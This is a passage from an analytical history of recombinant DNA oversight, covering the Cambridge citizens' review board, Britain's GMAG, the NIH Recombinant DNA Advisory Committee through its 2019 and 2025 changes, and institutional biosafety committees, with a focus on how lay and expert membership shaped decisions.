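The board reported to the health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received its findings on 5 January. It recommended allowing P3 work under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The council adopted them unanimously on 7 February in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which cites both the board's report and a follow-up report from the acting commissioner. The ordinance lists six additions to the federal rules:

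1. Each institution had to write a manual of procedures and train all laboratory staff in safety.
2. Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include several disciplines, a representative of the technicians and at least one community member with no tie to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve.
3. Every P3 experiment had to use a host and vector of at least EK2 grade, meaning *E. coli* so weakened that it rarely survived outside the laboratory.
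4. Institutions had to check the purity of their host strains and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
5. They had to try to detect whether host organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines.
6. They had to investigate unusual illnesses among the workers and report them to the city.

As the board had proposed, the ordinance also set up a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review experiments and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more containment than P3 with EK2. The board also asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry, keep a registry of people who worked with recombinant DNA, and pay for monitoring their health.

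### How well the board understood the problem

Both sides praised the result. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. This is decent evidence that the board was fair, though a compromise can please both sides without being technically right.

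Meselson's only reservation was about the EK2 rule. He thought the board's P3 conditions would be safe enough for P4 experiments, and doubted that any other NIH-funded site had a similar requirement. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule would add another layer of caution with little burden on researchers. Hayes had noticed that how well a containment level protects people depends on which experiments are assigned to it.

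NIH did relax its guidelines, so quickly that Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 work and Ptashne could do his experiments in an ordinary one. Hayes had therefore judged the regulatory system correctly. But the EK2 rule probably didn't prevent any harm, given what specialists soon concluded about the usual laboratory strain.

The board had borrowed the rule. Hayes said that the additional conditions came from the reports of other groups studying the research, and that EK2 came from a University of Michigan study. That study had proposed EK2 at every level of containment, but the university's regents limited it to P3 and P4 to save money. Borrowing a good precaution is competent behaviour for a lay board, but it is a different skill from finding a fault that the specialists have missed.

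The rules about workers also had local precedents. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat and the absence of occupational health services. The board also heard directly from technicians. Through its rules on training, monitoring and committee seats, it gave these workers more attention than the RAC had.

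Krimsky thought the board had also recognized two gaps in the federal approach. The guidelines concentrated on short-term risks, but an agent with a long latency period might make people ill years later, so the board wanted a national registry. Some members also doubted that safety tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. Both points required little knowledge of molecular biology and were sensible in 1976, when there was little evidence.

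The board largely took NIH's system for grading experiments on trust and, under its EK2 rule, relied on NIH to certify the weakened bacteria. It did not pursue what genetically altered organisms might do to soil or to evolution, or who would benefit from them. Sullivan had not asked it to. Park and Thacher regretted this omission but thought that no citizens' committee could easily have gone so far.

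Park and Thacher credit much of the board's critical attitude to the dissenting minority of local scientists and to the technicians who testified. Leber is less impressed by the episode and argues that later writers turned it into a myth. Citizens' committees were already common in Cambridge, and the council's hearings had mostly given scientists a new place to continue an existing argument. The journalist Barbara Culliton described the public debate as two scientific camps "slugging it out in public". Harvard and MIT drew on prestige, bringing eminent speakers to the hearings and getting James Watson and Paul Berg to write to Vellucci. These famous names evidently did not settle the matter, though the other side also had a Nobel laureate.

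An equally diligent board of residents in a town without dissenting biologists might have heard only one side. The Cambridge record is good evidence that laypeople can choose sensibly between specialists' arguments, but much weaker evidence that they could have found a hidden technical fault alone.

The citizens did better when the problem was local. In 1980 Biogen, a new biotechnology company, wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge, and the city reconvened the board to discuss it. The board found that many homes and businesses near the site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which often leaked into basements. Nobody yet knew whether the laboratory would be connected to them. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilize its waste before it reached the sewer. Knowledge of the sewers, like the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge of their hills, was relevant expertise that a panel of gene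 splicers would probably have lacked.

### After the ordinance

The board's rules did restrict some scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT and a signer of the 1974 letter, complained to the provost that Cambridge prohibited work that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, acknowledged that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but suggested that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, this was "a motivation to create them". The effect on Harvard was smaller at first because its P3 laboratories were not due to open until May or June 1977.

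Enforcement soon weakened. In spring 1979 the chair of the permanent biohazards committee warned that it had lost so many members it would no longer be properly constituted. Then Biogen's enquiry revealed that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. Sullivan revived the committee but told it "not to obstruct such activity" and to work out guidelines with the company. He had also chosen the citizens' board in 1976, when his hopes for the technology were rather different.

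The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) still required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines. Biogen had accepted the rules because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and because, according to its internal papers, the battle in Cambridge "has been fought". Neighbouring cities had no settled rules, and another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville after residents objected.

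The historian Luis Campos returned to the hearings in "Recombining Representation", a 2026 essay in *Science* whose title comes from a protest sign that read "No recombination without representation!" Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, an account of the essay, presents the sign as a claim that ordinary citizens deserved a say alongside the Nobel laureates in the room. According to the same account, the resulting policies helped make Cambridge a global centre of biotechnology. Campos thinks people still weigh the promise and risk of new technologies, including AI, in familiar ways.

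Biogen's papers support the economic part of this account, at least for one company, but commercial success doesn't show that the board judged the hazard correctly. "Representation" is also an odd word for what Sullivan created, since nobody had elected his members and he had passed over the people who would have spoken for either camp.

### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

Representation in the stricter sense is what Britain tried. In November 1976 Shirley Williams, the education and science secretary, named Sir Gordon Wolstenholme as the first chairman of the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, gives its task as examining laboratories' proposals, assessing the hazards and advising on precautions. A government working party had recommended the group. Williams announced most of the founding members in December, and the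 list in Hansard (1976) gives their posts but does not label their seats. The posts suggest this grouping:

| Background | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Chair | Gordon Wolstenholme, director of the CIBA Foundation |
| Research scientists | J. B. Brooksby (animal viruses), K. R. Dumbell (virology), H. J. Evans (chromosomes), R. J. C. Harris (microbiology), K. Mather (genetics), M. H. Richmond (bacteriology), J. H. Subak-Sharpe (virology) |
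| Industry | J. A. Gilby (Beechams), Bernard Langley (ICI) |
| Other | J. E. Lawrie (hospital clinician), John Maddox (director of the Nuffield Foundation), Brian Windeyer (former vice-chancellor of the University of London) |
| Employees | Appointments to follow after consultations |

The scientists knew more about disease organisms than the RAC's original members had. At least four of the seven specialized in viruses or bacteria, and Brooksby ran an institute for research on animal viruses. The three people in the "other" row presumably represented the general public. Two of them ran or had run large institutions, so they had much higher status than the members of the public on the Cambridge board.

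The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of British unions, nominated the members who represented employees. The government made the appointments, but the nominations gave these members a source of authority outside the ministry. The laboratory workers they represented would be the first people exposed if containment failed.

GMAG also had a wider remit than the RAC. Its terms of reference covered anyone carrying out genetic manipulation, including industry. It was to keep records of containment facilities and safety officers' qualifications, and to advise on health monitoring and staff training. Cambridge's board had needed months of testimony to put such matters on its agenda.

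### The quarrel over confidentiality

Companies did not want rivals to see their plans, and GMAG included people from other companies. On 16 December 1977 the group adopted a procedure for a six-month trial. If the originator of a proposal considered it commercially sensitive and the chairman agreed, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration would see it. The TUC's nominees abstained. They had still not signed the declaration the following month, when an MP, Arthur Lewis, asked why Wolstenholme had "banned" TUC representatives.

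Williams replied (Hansard, 1978) that most proposals would still go to the full group and that the TUC had not complained to her. So there was no formal ban, but the procedure did exclude members who would not sign. Union nominees had reason to be reluctant, because a representative who learns that a company plans hazardous work but cannot tell the people who will do it is not much use to them.

The rule affected employers' members differently, because an executive from one drug company could easily have a conflicting interest in another's proposal and would then have to stand aside. For the most sensitive industrial work, GMAG would therefore tend to lose both its employer and union members and rely on its academics and public figures, who had the least direct knowledge of factory conditions. The arrangement protected trade secrets but removed much of the reason for having a mixed panel.

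### The Brenner scheme

GMAG also developed a new way of grading experiments, named after Sydney Brenner, the molecular biologist who had promoted biological containment at Asilomar. Brenner was not among the members announced in December 1976. Susan Wright, who had earlier challenged the University of Michigan's plans, dates the scheme's development to 1977 and 1978 in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She treats British and American policy as variations on what Asilomar had begun.

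The grades at Asilomar had depended heavily on where the DNA came from, whereas Brenner's scheme looked at what an added gene might do. University of York safety guidance explains that it ranked hazards by giving probability ratings to three things:

- **Access:** how likely the organism or its DNA was to reach a part of the body where it could do harm.
- **Expression:** how likely the foreign gene was to make its product there.
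- **Damage:** how likely that product was to injure the person.

Harm requires all three, so the probabilities multiply. If each were one in a thousand, the chance of harm would be one in a billion. A weakened host would reduce access, and a gene that could not work in bacteria would reduce expression.

This probably made technical discussion easier for a mixed panel. A union member could ask which of the three steps a safety claim depended on, without mastering the whole subject. But the numbers were specialists' estimates, and a member who doubted one would have needed another specialist to challenge it. In its guidance, York later told its researchers to stop using the method because in many cases it had not reliably indicated the containment required, especially for newer and more complex modifications.

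### The end of GMAG

In December 1980 the education secretary, Mark Carlisle, proposed reappointing GMAG's chairman for two years. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, asked whether the country still needed the group. Carlisle defended it, and she allowed it two years before another review, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Social services (Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG))* (2014). Carlisle's successor, Keith Joseph, argued for winding it up and transferring its work to the Health and Safety Commission in his minute *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAC)*, declassified in 2014. Thatcher was unconvinced at first, according to Barclay's minute of the same title, also declassified in 2014, but she eventually agreed.

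Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group* gives the government's reasons for replacing GMAG. Experts increasingly thought the physical hazards were real but smaller than people had feared, and industry was starting to use genetic manipulation on a large scale. A new advisory committee under the Health and Safety Commission would take over once GMAG members' terms ended on 29 February 1984. Ministers did not blame the group's membership. Its end is therefore poor evidence against seating unions and employers, since a panel made up only of specialists might have looked just as unnecessary once the fear had faded.

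### Neutral judges and representatives

Cambridge's members had an advantage in independence. The board wrote in its report that its broad membership kept an "empathy factor" out of the discussion, meaning worry that the universities would lose money or researchers if the city banned the work. A panel of biologists could hardly have avoided that worry. The members also had no long-term seats to protect, and the city manager could do little to punish a structural engineer or a nun for an unwelcome report.

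Neutral people start with less knowledge and have less reason to stay. The Cambridge residents needed 75 hours of testimony to learn the subject, and within about two years the city's permanent committee was struggling to keep its members. Park and Thacher also warned that other towns could not rely on the selection procedure, because it depended on the attitude of whoever ran the local government. A city manager who wanted the laboratory built could just as easily have chosen nine residents who supported it.

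A representative is meant to have a stake in the panel's decisions. A union has continuing contact with the people at risk, has staff who can follow the subject for years, and can replace a nominee who gives up. If the union really controls the nomination, a minister will also find it harder to give the seat to a friend. The drawback is that the union's member may defend jobs or bargaining positions as well as safety, and will have divided duties whenever the panel's business is secret, a conflict that neutral members would not have faced in signing GMAG's declaration.

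These two bodies are a poor basis for judging which type of member produces better decisions, because their work differed. The Cambridge board answered one local question in public, and a council turned its answer into law, while GMAG advised a whole country on a stream of proposals, some of them confidential. The Cambridge residents seem not to have thought they had to choose between the two types, since they asked for the universities' biohazards committees to include both a technicians' representative, who would have a stake, and a community member with no tie to the institution.

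## The enlarged Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, 1978–2019

The RAC began as a committee of scientists. In late 1978 Joseph Califano, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, was ready to approve looser guidelines for recombinant DNA research, but he wanted a broader committee to administer them. On his orders, NIH expanded the RAC to 25 seats, about a third of which went to non-scientists.

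Eight or so members out of 25 could not carry a vote alone, but they could decide a question that divided the scientists. The new members included Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge citizens' board, and Ray Thornton, a former congressman who had chaired House hearings on recombinant DNA in 1977. Thornton became the RAC's chair around 1980. He was a layman in that he had never worked in a laboratory, but he had heard more testimony on the subject than most biologists had.

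Non-scientists first sat on the RAC in 1976, although a note by the National Library of Medicine mentions only Califano's order. At least two joined before that order. Emmette Redford, a political scientist at the University of Texas, joined in 1976, after the committee had drafted the guidelines, and LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, joined at about the same time. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001), Walters calls the original RAC "predominantly scientific", which leaves room for exceptions. Non-scientists had too few votes to matter much until Califano's order took effect in 1979.

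Paul Berg and the other scientists who protested against the change feared that laypeople would not understand the complex scientific issues. By then Berg no longer believed that the research was dangerous and opposed almost any new regulation, so he would probably have disliked a larger committee whoever sat on it. But his prediction could still be tested fairly, because the new members spent their first three years deciding how far to relax the rules.

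### Votes on relaxing the rules, 1979–1982

Most of the argument concerned *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain. About 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used it, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), so a rule for K-12 applied to most of the field's work.

In September 1979 the RAC voted to exempt most K-12 experiments from the guidelines. The vote did not split simply between scientists and laypeople. Susan Gottesman, a molecular biologist at NIH, voted with the minority. She thought the committee was moving too fast, and her main concern was a suggestion by the MIT biologist Jonathan King that altered bacteria in the gut might provoke the immune system to attack the body's own tissues.

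Fredrickson, who had the final decision as NIH director, heard both sides again in October. Wallace Rowe, an NIH virologist who had joined the RAC in 1975, presented the majority's case. Emmett Barkley, a specialist in laboratory safety, argued that the lowest level of physical containment, P1, already provided the protection that mattered for gut bacteria, and that P2 and P3 would add nothing. As a compromise, Fredrickson kept the experiments under the guidelines but moved them down to P1 and dropped the requirement to register them nationally. He also banned researchers at P1 from sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, because they could swallow bacteria that way.

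Fredrickson's compromise rules came out in January 1980 and lasted about eighteen months. Under them, many researchers who used K-12 now had to notify only their own institution's biosafety committee. NIH lowered the containment requirements again in November 1980. According to the Congressional Research Service, the RAC voted in July 1981 to exempt K-12 and a few other hosts after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for changes.

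In 1979, the enlarged committee was less cautious than Fredrickson, the official it advised. This counts against the expectation that the new members would make it more cautious. The minority may have been larger than it would have been on the old committee, and Fredrickson may have taken it more seriously as a result, but the outcome alone can't establish either.

A dispute that December is better evidence of what a lay member could add. The RAC spent much of a morning on a plan to clone pieces of the foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects cattle and was barred by law from the American mainland. Scientists at the government's laboratory on Plum Island, New York, would make the clones in high containment and ship them to Genentech, a biotechnology company near San Francisco, for vaccine work at P2, a lower containment level. The members heard that the last American outbreak had been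 in 1929. After they voted, Krimsky told them about another, the year before the meeting, among animals close to the Plum Island laboratory. One of the committee's scientists complained afterwards that none of the experts on the virus had mentioned it.

Krimsky could see why this was relevant without needing to know how to clone a virus. But he raised it too late to affect the vote. A fuller discussion might have ended the same way, since a cloned fragment of a virus is not the same as the live virus.

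In 1980 and 1981 some of the scientists who had organized Asilomar proposed abolishing the RAC, which they had helped to create, and turning its rules into a voluntary code. Thornton and Fredrickson supported looser guidelines but opposed this proposal, because they wanted a committee that could still advise scientists and reassure the public. NIH kept the RAC and still required the institutions it funded to comply with the guidelines. Thornton probably had some influence, because Congress knew him and he had no laboratory of his own that would benefit from less paperwork. Fredrickson's support must have mattered more, because NIH had the power to abolish the RAC.

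Walters thinks the enlargement worked. He argues that people came to see the committee as broadly representative of public opinion, which helped persuade legislators to leave it in charge. He estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set research back by two or three years at most. Walters served three terms on the committee and admired Fredrickson, so he was hardly a neutral judge of either. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* is far more critical. In her account, biologists and the new biotechnology industry pushed to remove the controls, and the evidence for safety came largely from work on one weak strain of bacteria. The committee had already decided which hazards mattered by the time the public members joined.

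Wright is more persuasive about control, since no major relaxation of the rules in those years seems to have failed because non-scientists opposed it. But by 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and stricter laypeople would mainly have delayed useful research, so this isn't evidence that the members judged badly. Walters is more persuasive about public confidence, although a committee can look representative without having much effect.

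The new members had even less influence over industry. From 1980 the RAC reviewed plans for large-scale production that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily. Members had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets, a question that had also divided Britain's GMAG. Fredrickson encouraged them to do this work until other agencies were ready, and was later pleased that the RAC had helped to prevent delays in moving products from the laboratory to the factory. Preventing such delays was a reasonable aim for NIH, though not quite the aim of an independent reviewer.

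### The turn to gene therapy

In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to try to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. One was in Israel and the other in Italy. Nobody had authorized the experiments. Fredrickson appointed a group of NIH employees, rather than the RAC, to investigate. They found that Cline had broken both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. NIH penalized his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. The RAC had helped to write the rules, but NIH enforced them through its control of funding.

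In its November 1982 report *Splicing Life*, a presidential commission on bioethics suggested, as one option, changing the RAC's goals and membership so that it could oversee attempts to put genes into people. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of the relevant rules, the RAC agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond. An interdisciplinary working group met twice that year and recommended that the RAC oversee the first human experiments, with a smaller group reviewing each plan before the full committee did.

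That smaller group was more mixed than the RAC. Its 15 members were three laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers, two specialists in public policy and one member of the public. Walters chaired it for seven years. In 1985 it produced its "Points to Consider", a set of questions that researchers had to answer before treating anyone. Many were technical, such as how the new gene would enter the patient's cells and what animal tests had found. Others concerned how the researchers would choose patients fairly, what they would tell those patients, and how they would protect their privacy.

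The document is probably the best case for the mixed design. Molecular biologists could have written the questions about vectors, and the original RAC might well have asked nothing else. The lawyers and ethicists knew about consent and patient selection, and mistakes there were as much a hazard of the new research as a stray virus. They were specialists in part of the problem, so it would be misleading to call them laypeople just because they did not work with DNA.

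The RAC granted the first approval on a split vote. In 1988 researchers at the National Cancer Institute wanted to insert a marker gene into cancer patients' immune cells to track where the cells went. The gene itself would not treat the disease. According to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), the plan was controversial because the investigators were reluctant to provide safety information that reviewers had requested.

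*Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the investigators, recounts that in October James Wyngaarden, Fredrickson's successor as NIH director, ruled that a split vote was not good enough for the first experiment of this kind and asked for unanimity. The investigator found this strange, since his research group rarely agreed unanimously on anything contentious. His team supplied more data, and in December the RAC approved the experiment by 13 votes to none, with one abstention.

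Wyngaarden's ruling gave the doubters far more influence than their numbers alone would have. An ordinary majority had been willing to proceed without the extra data, and the researchers provided the data only after the director refused to accept that majority. The 14 members in the second count were little more than half of a full committee.

Jeremy Rifkin, an anti-biotechnology activist, then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate. Many disabled people came to a RAC meeting to support him, and the investigator remembered the meeting as chaotic. After NIH settled the lawsuit, the team treated its first patient on 22 May 1989. The first approved attempt to treat a disease with a gene followed in 1990, in a child with a severe immune deficiency.

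### The plan to abolish the committee

At first, the small group and the full RAC both reviewed every human experiment before the NIH director approved it. NIH merged the two bodies in 1992 and then kept reducing the committee's work. It allowed written reviews between meetings, first for single patients and then for familiar kinds of trial. From 1995, trials with no new disease target or delivery method needed only Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval.

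On 8 July 1996 Harold Varmus, NIH's director and a Nobel laureate, proposed to abolish the RAC. A new advisory committee of only 6 to 10 people would replace it, NIH would hold regular conferences on gene therapy policy, and the FDA alone would approve trials. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) breaks down the 71 written comments on the proposal, not all of which addressed every point.

| Who commented | For ending the RAC | Against | For ending its approval of trials | Against |
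|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Industry | 8 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Current and former RAC members | 3 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Private citizens | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Ethics community | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Patient groups | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **All comments** | **20** | **41** | **23** | **24** |

The groups add up to more than the totals, presumably because NIH counted some comments under more than one heading. (The table omits professional societies, which appear twice in NIH's breakdown of the first question, with different figures.)

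A third of the industry comments on whether to keep the RAC were in favour, but none defended its power to approve trials. Companies evidently minded public discussion much less than a second body that could refuse permission. The patient groups did not share this view, although patients had the most to gain from faster trials.

Only six comments dealt with the size and composition of the proposed replacement. Four were opposed, partly because a committee that small could not cover the four fields of expertise the charter required. Some thought 12 to 15 members would be enough. Several other commentators warned that a new committee without the RAC's reputation might fail to attract good members. This is an argument for the committee's own prestige, which would help it recruit experts.

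Varmus partly gave way in November. He kept the RAC's name, cut the committee from 25 members to 15, and let it keep discussing novel trials in public, but he removed its power to approve them. NIH argued that the FDA had the legal authority to approve trials and that a second approval duplicated the FDA's work. It also worried that people took NIH's approval on safety grounds as a scientific endorsement, when some of the early trials had poor designs and too little animal evidence.

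There were serious arguments for the change, since the FDA had by then built up expertise in gene therapy and NIH had no regulatory authority over it. But the FDA reviewed applications in private and, according to opponents of the change, did not routinely consider ethical questions. Some commentators also predicted that the FDA could ignore a committee that had no power of approval.

### Jesse Gelsinger

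People with ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited liver disorder, cannot properly dispose of ammonia. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proposed to give them a working copy of the missing gene inside an adenovirus, a modified cold virus. According to CDEK, a database of drug trials, the participants would be adults with a partial form of the disease and no symptoms, treated in groups of three. Researchers would observe each group for three weeks before giving the next group a higher dose into the liver.

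The RAC first reviewed the plan at its meeting on 4 and 5 December 1995, according to a list of documents compiled by CIRCARE, an advocacy group for research subjects. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1995) shows that Walters chaired the meeting. The committee could still refuse approval at that point.

Two reviewers thought it too dangerous to put the virus directly into the livers of people who were fairly well. The researchers had chosen stable adults because the parents of a dying baby could hardly give free consent. They offered to put the virus into a vein instead, and the RAC approved the trial on that basis. The FDA later had them go back to delivering it directly to the liver, reasoning that the virus would end up there anyway. Nobody told the RAC, which NIH was then reorganizing. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had kept his disease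 under control with diet and drugs, received the virus through an artery to his liver and died four days later.

The reviewers' advice lapsed because another agency had final authority over the design and had no duty to send changes back to the committee. A lack of domain expertise does not explain the lapse, since the reviewers had identified a genuine danger nearly four years early.

Gelsinger might have died even if the RAC had kept its powers. The FDA had a reasonable argument about where the virus would go, and an infusion into a vein might also have killed him. The stronger objection to the trial was that it gave a risky treatment to people who were well. The RAC had the power to reject the trial on those grounds in 1995, but it accepted a compromise.

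The committee met three months after his death, and the front page of NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1999) carried a standing caution that the committee's recommendations "should not be considered as final or accepted". Several reforms followed, but the RAC did not regain its power of approval. In 2000 NIH moved the RAC's review ahead of the local committees' reviews so that they could read its advice before deciding. The FDA announced closer monitoring of gene therapy trials, and in 2004 the two agencies opened a public database of trials where reviewers could look up earlier discussions.

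### The 2014 review and the end of protocol review

NIH eventually asked the Institute of Medicine, the medical arm of the National Academies, whether the RAC still needed to review individual trials. The Institute of Medicine answered that it should do so only in exceptional cases. Researchers knew much more about the risks by 2014, and the RAC was already choosing as few as 20 percent of the submitted trials for public discussion. The review recommended reserving the committee for trials that other bodies could not assess adequately and that met at least one of three conditions:

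- The trial would use a new vector, gene or delivery method in people for the first time.
- Its safety data came from a new animal or laboratory model of unproven value.
- Its vector or delivery method had possible toxic effects that were not widely known.

The NIH director could also select trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns. The review recommended that the director choose these cases, in consultation with local committees, to end the RAC's role as a "self-perpetuating body". The phrase referred to the RAC both selecting trials and reviewing them, which gave it an interest in finding more work, and not to how its members were chosen, since NIH appointed them. That concern is reasonable for any committee, but the RAC did not pursue this interest very hard, since it selected only about one in five of the trials it saw.

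The Institute of Medicine applied its conditions to recent cases, including a trial that planned to inject a virus called Toca 511 into the veins of patients with brain tumours. The RAC had picked the trial for discussion because a patient in an earlier study, who had received the virus in the brain, developed a fever and a partly collapsed lung and had large amounts of the virus in the blood. The Institute thought the trial might still qualify for discussion under its stricter test. It noted that neither the trial plan nor the consent form properly discussed the risks of injecting the virus into a vein compared with the tumour or the brain.

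A second trial would deliver a gene to the brain and spinal cord of children with giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve disease. Neither the gene nor this way of delivering it had been tried in people, so the trial clearly qualified. Such cases suggest that the committee was still good at picking out trials with unusual dangers. The Institute of Medicine did not dispute this, but argued for cutting back because most trials were no longer unusual.

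*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* explains that in 2016 NIH gave local boards, rather than its director, the job of deciding whether a trial needed RAC review. The Institute of Medicine had acknowledged that some local boards lacked the expertise to review gene therapy properly. Such a board may also fail to notice that it needs help, and it belongs to the institution that wants to run the trial.

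In August 2018 NIH and the FDA proposed to end the RAC's review of trials altogether. That October *Science* published *Protect NIH's DNA advisory committee* (Adelman, Albritton and colleagues, 2018), a letter of protest from 19 people, including former members of the committee. Most worked at medical schools and universities. The signers included a clinical ethicist at the University of Chicago, a professor in its divinity school and a scientist at a biotechnology company. People who have served on a committee for years tend to value it, so the protest is not neutral evidence. But many signers worked in gene therapy or virology and could expect less paperwork if the reviews stopped, which makes their objection harder to dismiss as self-interest.

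NIH went ahead in April 2019, deleting the review procedure from its guidelines and turning the RAC into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC).

### The successor committee

NExTRAC advised the NIH director on emerging biotechnologies when NIH asked, but did not review trials. In 2021 it reported on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and in 2023 it reported on the use of personal data in research. Its last project was a plan for involving the public in clinical research.

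In May 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's new director, emailed members that the committee would close. According to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he praised their plan to rebuild public trust, one of his priorities, at their final meeting that autumn, and some panelists were understandably confused.

In *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Abrams (2026) dates the formal termination of NIH's Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) to June 2025 and says the official reason was to cut costs. The committee's charter put its running costs at about $208,000 a year, plus about $212,000 for staff. NIH filed a renewed charter on 24 September 2025, three months after the termination date. The most likely explanation is that NIH needed a valid charter for the last meeting and for the final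 report, which is dated November. In August 2026 the NExTRAC page still listed a chair and 13 members and did not mention that the committee had ended.

NExTRAC was one of 75 advisory committees that the health department closed in 2025, more than a quarter of the department's total, so its closure probably had little to do with its members' performance.

### Changes in membership and in powers

The committee's powers and its rules for choosing members changed several times over these four decades. The 2005 terms come from NIH's *Charter Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee*.

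| Date | Seats | Who appointed | Places for people outside the relevant sciences | Power over human trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 25 | Health secretary | About a third | None under way with approval |
| 1996 proposal for a replacement | 6–10 | Not specified | Ethics and public advocacy represented | Advice only |
| 1996 revised plan | 15 | Health secretary or a delegate | At least 4 | Public discussion of novel trials |
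| 2005 | Up to 21 | NIH director | At least 4 | Public discussion of selected trials |
| 2025 (NExTRAC) | Up to 25 | NIH director | "As needed", with no minimum | None |

The share of seats guaranteed to outsiders fell from about a third to none, and the power to appoint members moved from the health secretary to the director of the agency that funded much of the research. Both changes could have made the committee less independent. The director could now decide whether to appoint outsiders, and NExTRAC's last members still included a political scientist, a law professor and the chair of an Alaska Native health organization.

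The committee's membership affected its questions more visibly than its votes. The mixed working group brought consent and the fair selection of patients into the review of gene therapy, and Krimsky raised an outbreak that the virologists had not mentioned. But the enlarged RAC relaxed the laboratory rules about as readily as a committee of biologists might have, and some of the most determined resistance to relaxing them came from its scientists.

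The RAC's decline after 1996 had more to do with its powers than its membership. It had relevant expertise both when it reviewed the Gelsinger trial in 1995 and when it picked out the Toca 511 trial in 2013. Between those dates it lost its ability to stop an experiment, and different members could not have restored that power. But the FDA was growing more competent, and NIH removed the power partly on the ground that the FDA could now do the job. The RAC might therefore have mattered less by then even if it had kept its veto.

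Walters gave five reasons in defence of NIH's early oversight, and only one was the broader membership of 1978. Others were that researchers risked losing federal money if they broke the rules, that the committee met in public, and that Fredrickson supported it while leaving it free to reach its own conclusions. The last of these depended on who was director. In 2000 Walters saw good theoretical reasons for such a committee to report to a cabinet secretary or an independent agency instead of the agency that funds the research. A cabinet secretary had broadened the RAC in 1978, but a cabinet department closed its successor in 2025, so only the independent agency would have offered much protection.

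## Biosafety committees inside research institutions, 1976–2026

After NIH ended the RAC's review of gene therapy trials in 2019, a trial still needed approval from a committee at the institution that wanted to run it. These local committees are almost as old as the RAC. In its 1976 guidelines, NIH told institutions that took its money for recombinant DNA research to set them up, and it now calls them institutional biosafety committees. They review far more experiments than the RAC ever did, and most of their members are colleagues of the applicants.

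A researcher who wants to alter a virus, for instance, sends the committee a plan. The members judge what containment the work needs, from biosafety level 1 to level 4 (which replaced P1 to P4), and whether the laboratory, procedures and staff are good enough. Researchers can begin the least risky experiments as soon as they notify the committee. Riskier work cannot start until the committee approves it, and a few kinds of experiment also need NIH's approval.

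The institution appoints the committee's members, including those from outside. At Tennessee Tech (2026), the university's president names them for three years and decides whether to reappoint them. At UNT Health, a medical university in Texas, the vice president for research does so. That official usually wants research to grow, and so is an awkward choice to appoint reviewers who can delay it.

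### The membership rule

GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) quotes the NIH director, who hoped in 1976 that the experience, expertise and diversity of a committee's members would "ensure respect for its advice and counsel". Cambridge required a community member in 1977. NIH followed in the 1978 revision of its guidelines, which required at least two members, making up at least a fifth of the committee, to have no other tie to the institution. NIH later dropped the one-fifth requirement. By the time of its *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009), the minimum was two outside members regardless of the committee's size.

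The current rule, in the guidelines that NIH (2024) issued in April 2024, requires:

- At least five members. Together they must have experience and expertise in recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid technology, and be able to assess the safety of the research and identify any risk to public health or the environment.
- At least two members who are not otherwise affiliated with the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and environmental protection.
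- An expert in containing plants, plant pathogens or plant pests if the committee must approve certain plant experiments, and a scientist with expertise in animal containment if it must approve certain animal experiments.
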